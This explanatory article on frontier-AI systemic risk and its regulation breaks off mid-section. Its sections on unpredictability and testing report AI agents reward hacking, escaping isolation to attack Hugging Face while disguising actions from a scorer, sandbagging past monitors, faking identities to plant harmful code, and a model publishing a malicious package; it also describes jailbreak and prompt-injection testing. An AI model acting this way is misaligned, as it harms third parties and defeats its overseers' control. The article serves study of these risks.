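# Systemic risks from frontier AI models and how regulators weigh them

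## What systemic risk means and who regulates it

In AI regulation, a systemic risk is a risk of harm at the scale of a whole society, market or financial system. It comes from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products, so one model may run a chatbot, a bank's coding tools and a hospital's records search. Since 2024 the European Union, the US federal government, California, New York and Europe's financial authorities have adopted laws or issued orders or warnings about such models, but they use terms in slightly different ways.

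The frontier changes every few months. As of December 2026, it includes Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 from the US company Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI, and Google's Gemini 4 family. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither did Epoch's own work to the standard Epoch expects of an employee. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026), which also tested new Chinese models, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 professional tasks. Regulators define the frontier differently. California uses the amount of training computation, while the US government and the EU's financial authorities use skill in cyber operations.

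### Hazard, risk and safeguard

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A one-in-ten chance of 100 deaths and a one-in-100,000 chance of a million deaths both come to ten expected deaths. But the Act does not define the combination as a product, so a regulator may still treat the second risk as worse. Systemic risks tend to be like the second, with a small and poorly known probability of a very large harm.

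A hazard is whatever could do the harm, and a safeguard is a measure that makes the harm less likely or less severe. For example, Anthropic's newest release, Fable and Mythos, is a single underlying model offered in two forms, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and anyone may use it. Organizations that want Mythos for security or biomedical work have to apply through a verification program. The hazard is the same in both because the model's abilities are the same, but the likelihood that an attacker gets to use those abilities differs. Other safeguards make the harm less severe. A bank that can restore its systems within an hour, for instance, loses less to the same attack.

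The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide that companies can use to comply with the Act, lists a broad range of hazards as sources of systemic risk. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code covers what a model can do, such as planning far ahead, and what it tends to do, such as resisting changes to its goals. It also covers the model's setting, including the tools it can access and how many people use it.

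Company risk managers often define risk more broadly than the AI Act does. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two international standards. ISO 31000, written for organizations in general, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including gains. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, covers only the probability and severity of harm to people, so a late product launch counts as a risk only under ISO 31000. The AI Act is much closer to Guide 51.

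### Three legal definitions

Article 3(65) of the AI Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer through the firms that build on it to the final users, for example when a flaw in a popular model appears in every product built on it.

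The definition sets no threshold for deaths or financial losses. It excludes harm that a weaker model could also cause, and harm confined to one user or one firm. What qualifies also changes over time, because an ability that only the best models had in 2024 may be ordinary two years later. The Commission's chapter adds some features that suggest a systemic risk but aren't required for one: the harm arrives faster than anyone can respond, it sets off other harms, it is hard to reverse, or a few people can do damage far out of proportion to their number.

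California's legislators did write numbers. Their law, SB 53, enacted in September 2025, uses the term catastrophic risk. In the text that a public archive of AI laws carries as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

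- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft puts the threshold at more than 100 people; the Assembly's September 2025 analysis gives the final figure of 50. Legislators also made exceptions for information that people could find in much the same form without a foundation model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

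Because of the phrase about human oversight, an attack in which a hacker steers the model throughout seems to fall outside the cyber clause, however large the damage, whereas help with a bioweapon counts regardless of who is in charge. California's definition also excludes slow harm, because it has no single incident, and damage to elections or rights, because it is neither injury nor lost property. The definition is wider than the AI Act's in one respect, since it covers the development, storage and internal use of a model. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research or prototyping that have not yet reached the market. The Code narrows that gap, because companies that sign it agree to assess risks during development too.

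Financial authorities used the term "systemic risk" long before anyone regulated AI. In April 2009, during the financial crisis, G20 leaders asked for a way to tell which institutions and markets were systemically important. Staff of the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board responded with *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009). They found that most G20 members had no formal definition of systemic risk, and defined it as a risk of disruption to financial services that is caused by an impairment of all or part of the financial system and could seriously damage the real economy.

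An event is systemic only if it meets both halves of this definition. A collapse in share prices qualifies if it weakens banks until they cut their lending, but not if it only makes people spend less because they feel poorer. Shocks from outside the financial system also count, so the definition can cover an AI-driven attack on a payment system. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) uses nearly the same wording, and the *systemic risk* entry in the glossary of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is close to it.

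IMF, BIS and FSB staff proposed judging how systemic an institution is by its size, whether others could take over its services, and its links to the rest of the system. They warned that systemic importance is a matter of degree and changes with the state of the economy. The same criteria apply easily to an AI model that hundreds of banks use and could not quickly replace.

Applied to some invented cases, the three definitions come apart like this:

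| The risk that ... | AI Act: systemic? | SB 53: catastrophic? | Finance: systemic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a frontier model gives expert help to a group whose pathogen kills 200 people | Yes | Yes | Only if financial services fail as a result |
| a frontier model covertly sways voters in several countries | Yes | No | No |
| a frontier model, acting alone, shuts down a payment system for days | Yes | Only above 50 casualties or $1 billion in property | Yes, if the wider economy suffers |
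| human hackers steer a frontier model through the same attack | Yes | Probably not | Yes, if the wider economy suffers |
| banks fail together on bad mortgages | No | No | Yes |

### The four risks the EU names

The AI Act's definition is too general to test a model against, so the Code names four risks. Every company that signs the Code must assess all four and look for others.

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk: a model makes it much easier for malicious people to obtain or use such weapons, or makes the weapons more destructive. Accidents count too.
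- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: a model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure, for instance by finding software flaws and writing the code that exploits them.
- Harmful manipulation: a model distorts what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

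The first three risks have counterparts in SB 53, though cyber offence appears in a narrower form. Manipulation has no counterpart and is the hardest to fit into a law based on casualty counts, because its effects are spread thinly over many people.

### Three security risks that pull against each other

Three more basic problems underlie these legal categories. Unpredictable behaviour is the risk that a model shows behaviour or abilities its makers did not foresee. Limited assurance is the risk of relying on a model that no test has yet shown to be trustworthy. Falling behind is the loss of security a country or firm suffers when rivals or attackers have more capable AI than it does.

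Unpredictable behaviour and limited assurance are reasons to hold a model back, test it for longer or restrict who may use it. These steps delay or deny access, and whoever is waiting falls behind. But a government that rushes a model into its defences to keep up with a rival also takes on any flaws the testers missed.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that watches over the financial system as a whole, describes a series of events from a few months of 2026 in its note *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had trained their newest models to write good code. Cyber skill was not the main aim, but the models proved able to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems. Both companies judged open access too dangerous and let selected organizations, at first mainly American ones,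 use the models to repair their software. Neither company initially gave access to institutions in the EU, although the flaws lay in software that almost everyone runs. Access later widened to some EU countries, but Anthropic then withdrew it, citing US export controls. Restricting the models was a sensible precaution against misuse, but it also put European banks at a disadvantage because they lagged in access.

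### Who may do what

The US federal roles below come from Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

- The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models and enforces the AI Act's rules on the companies that provide them.
- The US National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities.
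- The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issues binding directives on the cyber defence of civilian federal agencies. It also helps operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get security tools, in some cases covered models.
- The US Treasury leads the work on a voluntary clearinghouse through which government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws and the patches for them.
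- The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, through the Secretary of Commerce, advises on the tests and on the scheme for early access to models.
- The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but has no regulation to enforce.
- California's Office of Emergency Services receives companies' reports of serious incidents and confidential summaries of their risk assessments. The California Legislature cut the maximum penalty under SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was in progress.
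- The European Systemic Risk Board issues warnings and recommendations and monitors what follows. Ordering an AI company to do something is not among its tasks. It used its power to warn in July 2026, when it published its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026).

The American federal scheme is voluntary. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under the order, this cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence. New York has also passed legislation on frontier models. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June 2026 that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

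Regulators with legal power do not always have the technical skill to match. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Commission's chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. They pointed to the British institute as a model for recruitment, which pays well above normal government salaries and hires from the leading AI companies.

### The five steps of risk management

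Engineers and insurers were managing risk long before frontier AI, and regulators have largely borrowed their procedure. Standards differ in detail, but Ziosi and colleagues find that they share five steps. These steps would apply, for example, to a developer about to release a model with strong hacking skills.

1. Planning. The developer settles what the assessment covers and what it is meant to achieve, and fixes the criteria for how much risk is acceptable.
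2. Identification. It works out what could go wrong, from what source and with what consequences, and which controls already exist. One entry might be a criminal group that uses the model to break into a power company.
3. Analysis. It gathers evidence on how likely that is and how bad it would be.
4. Evaluation. It compares the result with the criteria from the planning step and decides whether the risk is acceptable.
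5. Mitigation. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards until the risk is acceptable.

A company that sets its criteria after seeing the test scores can always choose criteria that the model meets, so the criteria should come first. Under the Code, a signatory first writes down its criteria in a safety framework, then identifies, analyses and evaluates the risks of each model. If the risks are not acceptable, it adds safeguards and starts again from identification. Where the science does not yet permit a complete assessment, signatories recognize the precautionary principle, and they agree to consider where the technology is heading as well as what it can do now.

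Most AI risk standards fit frontier models imperfectly. They predate these models and assume a narrow system with a stated purpose, such as reading X-rays, so planning begins with the intended use. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and its abilities depend on the tools and instructions that other people give it, so the developer also has to consider how people might misuse it. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organizations do not do this systematically.

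## Why the behaviour of frontier models is hard to predict

Frontier models can surprise their developers in two ways. A model may have an ability that nobody aimed for, such as breaking into computer networks, or it may do something that nobody asked for, such as cheating on a test. An unexpected ability matters mostly because of who might use it, whereas unexpected behaviour can cause harm without any malicious user.

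### Why loss is easier to forecast than skill

A language model first learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. For each token, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the loss is the average penalty. As developers scale up training, the loss falls along a smooth curve, roughly

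L = a + b / C^k

where C is the amount of computation and a, b and k are constants. Developers estimate the constants from small, cheap training runs, then predict the loss of a much larger run before they pay for it.

A forecast of the loss is of little use for predicting any one skill, because the loss is an average over everything from recipes to tax law. A large gain in a rare skill, such as writing code that exploits a software flaw, hardly changes it. Success at long tasks is also hard to predict. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the attack is p^32, which is about 3% for p = 0.90, 19% for p = 0.95 and 72% for p = 0.99. Steady improvement at each step therefore looks like a sudden gain in the ability to carry out the whole attack.

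The formula is a simplification, because a real attacker can retry a failed step. A developer who tracked p in smaller models might still predict the jump, but would first have to think of measuring that skill. p can also change after the initial training, depending on further training on particular tasks, the tools a user connects, and how many tokens the model may use on a problem.

### Cyber skill as a by-product

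The cyber skills that models showed in spring 2026 were a side effect of training them to write code. The ESRB infers from this that a model trained specifically to find weaknesses could presumably do even better, and that other models will soon match the first models with these skills. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly thinks that cyber skill increasingly comes with general gains in programming and in working without supervision, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

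AISI measures this skill with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model attacks on its own. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. The attacker starts with a foothold inside, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish. Models from the end of 2025 completed about 11 steps (34%) on average. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, although it averaged 22 over ten attempts.

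The table adds later results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, and from the harder range Zero Energy. Constantin (2026) reported the Zero Energy results in December in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Results published | Model | Range | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts |
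| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test network with no deliberately planted way in, whereas earlier ranges had a weak path built in for models to find. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network follows many practices that security experts recommend. The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its ranges before. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4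 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Some of the conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company with alert defenders would be a harder target. But GPT-5.6 Sol also ran without its cyber safeguards and never succeeded, so missing safeguards alone cannot explain the jump between model generations.

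The size of that jump depends heavily on the test. On Zero Energy, the success rate rose from 0% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares the same models on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use real software and hardware. There the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, and neither model solved any "elite" challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. That gap is small and may be noise, but it is a reason to be cautious about using human ideas of difficulty to predict what a model can do.

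Even after a model is finished, its developer may not be sure what it can do. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached "Critical", a level in the company's own safety framework. A Critical model can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating when it launched the model in November, and AISI considers its own results consistent with the rating.

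### How a score rewards unwanted means

Unexpected behaviour often begins with reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes whatever led to a high score more likely. The grader, often a computer program, checks only what its designers thought to measure. If a forbidden shortcut scores as well as doing the task properly, training reinforces the shortcut. Researchers call exploiting such shortcuts reward hacking. About a decade ago, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race.

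More capable models find more elaborate shortcuts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent got hold of the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. OpenAI also describes an agent that had to give a social media post a particular time stamp through an interface with no way to set the time. That agent took control of parts of its test computer, changed the time and received a reward. The training rewarded both agents for breaking into systems, although nobody had set out to teach them to do so.

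Better graders would catch these two cases. OpenAI reports that it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen, but also that reward hacks are hard to distinguish from legitimate solutions, because developers sometimes want a model to find unexpected shortcuts. Training runs are so large that they always include some broken or impossible tasks, and a model can earn a reward on an impossible task only by cheating.

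### Narrow training, broad change

Fine-tuning, or extra training on a small, specialized dataset, can also change how a model behaves outside the narrow task it was trained on. When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code or other risky material, the models began to behave badly on unrelated tasks, an effect called emergent misalignment. In a typical experiment, researchers fine-tune a well-behaved model on bad answers in one field, ask it about other subjects, and have a judge, usually another AI model, rate the replies.

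*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and a dataset of risky financial material. The share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and the model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

One explanation is that a model learns many characters from its training text, and that bad examples bring out an unpleasant one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested this by looking at activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Fine-tuning produced misaligned answers 27.7% of the time, but none when the researchers blocked a small set of patterns in the activations during fine-tuning. Adding the same patterns to a model that had not been fine-tuned made it misbehave too. In *What Shapes Emergent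 Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that activations recorded before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards, so the damage is uneven but not wholly random.

Other researchers doubt that the effect is general. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large, which is hard to reconcile with the 40.7% rate in the much smaller Llama model. Models usually learned the intended task before they began to misbehave, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept more than 90% of task performance.

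Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a follow-up from November, cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or cut-off. The rate also doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. The follow-up says that the cause is still contested and that the known remedies are partial. Some remedies only hide the problem, so that a model passes the standard tests but still misbehaves when a particular cue appears.

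The exact rates measured in these experiments therefore don't carry over from one model to another, but the effect itself has appeared in several models. This matters in practice because developers and their customers routinely fine-tune models, and fine-tuning on a dataset about one subject could make an earlier safety assessment wrong about quite different subjects.

### The Hugging Face incident

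In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent, a copy of a model that works by itself with software tools, receives a program with a known flaw. To pass, it must exploit that flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but over several days agents broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets.

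OpenAI invited the nonprofit evaluator METR to investigate together with a researcher from Redwood Research, and they spent six days on OpenAI's premises. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

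The agents divided up the work. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and others gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the group. At Hugging Face, they ran code on 41 production servers, obtained limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorization.

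Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of a mistake in the benchmark. The flaw they had to use did not let anyone in. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon found a way to work out the flags without doing the tasks, but their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read their records and disqualify them.

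METR infers that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on agents searching for solutions online, although it too found that many carried on for days after they had the right flag. Both organisations agree that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and that the effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag.

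The agents' written reasoning also shows that many recognized the attack as outside their task. Of 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90% soon joined in anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help the others. A few refused, and one described the intrusion as "clearly unethical". About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained actions that agents had disguised, all in small experiments. Where agents gave a reason for tampering with their records, it was to deceive the automated scorer, not people.

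The agents' motive is uncertain, partly because it is inferred from what they wrote, and a model's written reasoning may not show everything that drives its behaviour. METR also had far too much material to read by hand, so it gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in these agents' analysis but isn't confident that it would have caught any.

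METR's remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the evidence on that comes from OpenAI. The company found that out-of-bounds probing increased during a training run that contributed to the research model. Unauthorized contact between agents stayed roughly constant over that run, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this grew out of legitimate teamwork training, which rewards agents for cooperating through an approved channel.

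### Was it an ordinary engineering failure?

Some security specialists think these events have ordinary explanations. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* blames poor governance and warns that inflated claims obscure how AI is changing security. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and to warning signs that OpenAI missed.

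OpenAI's own findings give this view considerable support. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that it did not need to be stopped. The agents were given broken tasks and very large reasoning budgets, without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public products. The company describes the incident as an outlier that required a rare combination of circumstances. In later tests, agents' tendency to break into infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face.

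Better engineering would probably have stopped this attack or cut it short, but it is less clear that it would have made the agents' conduct predictable. The first signs came in May, during ordinary work rather than hacking tests. One agent was trying to fill in a spreadsheet whose source files it couldn't reach, and another was looking for a missing protein file. METR adds that agents from other companies have set up similar message boards. OpenAI had tested its isolation measures before the incident, but the agents got past them through flaws nobody knew about. OpenAI's reviewers tuned their monitoring methods with hindsight, so the good results on this incident may not carry over to others.

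Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a company runs tens of thousands of agents, because a single agent can pass what it finds to all the rest. One agent posted working Hugging Face credentials to the board, and hundreds later joined the attack. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot", a phrase OpenAI also uses. That description is compatible with the engineering explanation, because a company can fix every fault the incident exposed and still not know what its next model will do when a task goes wrong.

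### What unpredictability does to a regulator's estimate

A regulator who wants to know how dangerous models will be in a year can start from AISI's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with 80% reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's cyber tasks. In November 2025 AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. A horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes after a year at the first rate and about 94 minutes at the second.

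Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which came next, substantially exceeded both rates, and in May AISI could not tell whether these models were an exception or the start of a faster trend. The February estimate had stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, but that check shows only how well the curve fits past models, and the next model may not follow it.

Estimates of a model's time horizon are least certain at the upper end, where a regulator most needs a limit. AISI had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI capped its token use. The test therefore showed that the model's horizon was long, but revealed little about how long.

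Estimates also go out of date between releases. The newer version of Mythos Preview doubled the original's success rate on The Last Ones, without a product launch to prompt a new assessment. After the first tests on the Zero Energy range, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

Forecasters don't even have a trend line to extend for a model's conduct. How often a model misbehaves depends on its task, instructions and safeguards, and the hundredfold difference that OpenAI measured came from changing the software and instructions around the model. A regulator could have underestimated the danger in OpenAI's laboratory by a factor of a hundred by relying on a test under ChatGPT's normal conditions, or overestimated the danger to ordinary users by as much by relying on the laboratory figure.

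## Why tests cannot yet show that a model is trustworthy

Assurance is justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in use. In aviation, it can be expressed as a number. Certification rules for large airliners require that any system failure that would destroy the aircraft be expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can't fly a prototype for that long, so they calculate the rate from the failure rates of its parts. Suppose the aircraft crashes only if two independent hydraulic systems fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. The chance of both failing in any given hour is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in ten billion.

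To do this calculation, engineers need to understand the design well enough to identify which combinations of failures are fatal. They also need failure data for the parts and an operating environment that stays within known limits, because they can't use a pump's record in normal flight to predict how it will perform outside the approved range of speeds and temperatures. Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of reactor accidents in much the same way.

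Several features of frontier models make it hard for tests to show that they are trustworthy. Developers know a model's architecture, but its behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers set during training, and researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output. Most failure data come from earlier models, because developers release new ones every few months. Users can also give a model almost any task and connect it to all sorts of tools, so there are hardly any limits on the conditions in which it operates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, concludes that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours.

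Developers and regulators therefore rely heavily on tests. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in the real world, and they give three reasons. Many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are meant to measure, for instance because a model can find the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. Good scores don't reliably predict behaviour in use. And testers cannot anticipate every way a model might fail, so finding no risks does not show that the risks are low.

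### A failed attempt proves little

Completing a dangerous task in a test shows that a model has the ability, but failing does not show that it lacks the ability, because it may not have had the right tool, enough time or a good prompt. Testers try to bring out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation. The elicitation gap is the difference between the best result they get and the best anyone could get. Nobody can measure this gap directly, because nobody knows the best possible result. Attackers may also spend much longer on a model than its testers did.

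Safety training makes capability tests harder to interpret, because a model may refuse a task that it could do. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that OpenAI counted refusals as successes in its capability tests for GPT-6 Astra. This choice is cautious because it risks overestimating the model's abilities rather than underestimating them, but another company could score the same answers differently.

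A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests in which Astra, when told to sandbag, did so without alerting monitors built to catch it. This makes a low score less reassuring, though it doesn't show that Astra sandbags unprompted.

Once a model passes nearly every task in a test, the test no longer gives an upper limit on the model's ability. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report, this has happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether models can automate research. Anthropic still rates that risk as low, but with less confidence than before.

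### Test conditions differ from use

Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

Small differences in a test can matter just as much. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and planted a second copy of the answer in nearby infrastructure that the models had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that infrastructure 55.4% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this result doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings.

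AISI then ran a similar test, a simulated hacking exercise in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. In some runs it invented identities to persuade the developers of open-source software to accept harmful code. When AISI ruled out internet use more explicitly in the instructions, the count fell to 2 of 500.

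Anthropic learned about such differences from real incidents. In four cases, Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error meant the models could reach the internet. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic reports that its audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs of both simulation and reality. It has since added one but thinks other gaps probably remain.

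Developers can make tests more realistic by replaying real work. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had two models, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, produce the next step. Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times. When a judge model was asked to tell the original record from Astra's simulated version, it chose the wrong one 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% that perfect realism would give. This is good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol on such work, but it covers only tasks from OpenAI's staff.

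### A model may recognise the test

Some models now often mention in their written reasoning that they may be in a test. At a high reasoning setting, Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples and 27.7% of those from the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. A model that behaves well because it thinks it is being tested may behave differently when it doesn't think so. Given these rates and its short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

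The rate was lower in the replayed coding tasks, at 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Test awareness is therefore less likely to explain Astra's advantage, although the check misses any awareness that a model does not write down.

Test awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Astra often wrote that AISI's environment might be a simulation, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected Astra's actions. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that it is in a simulation, the 60 attacks overstate the danger. But a model can reach that conclusion wrongly, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while attacking real systems. Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the record of these attacks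 with stronger signs that the systems were real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

### Safeguards face known attacks, and results age

Developers test safeguards by attacking them, but they can use only attacks that they or their tools have found, and finding new ones takes skill. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who got past safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Vanschoren (2025) warns that expert adversaries may get round fixed benchmarks, and recommends adding human attackers and monitoring after release.

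OpenAI tries to allow for new attacks in its tests. In one set, half the prompts came from an attacker model that had played no part in Astra's training, and other tests use attackers that adapt to the model's replies. The result still depends on who attacks. In OpenAI's own tests of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts. At that rate, an attacker with 15 independent attempts would have about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once. The security company Gray Swan used its own collection of 1,810 attacks and estimated a success rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts.

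Test results also go out of date, because tools improve and customers fine-tune models after testing. OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September 2026. By the end of the month it had updated some of the alignment tests and added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents powered by the same model. An agent that runs all day has far more opportunity to do harm than a chatbot that answers one question, so a developer cannot assume the chatbot's results apply to the agent.

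### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of runs. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

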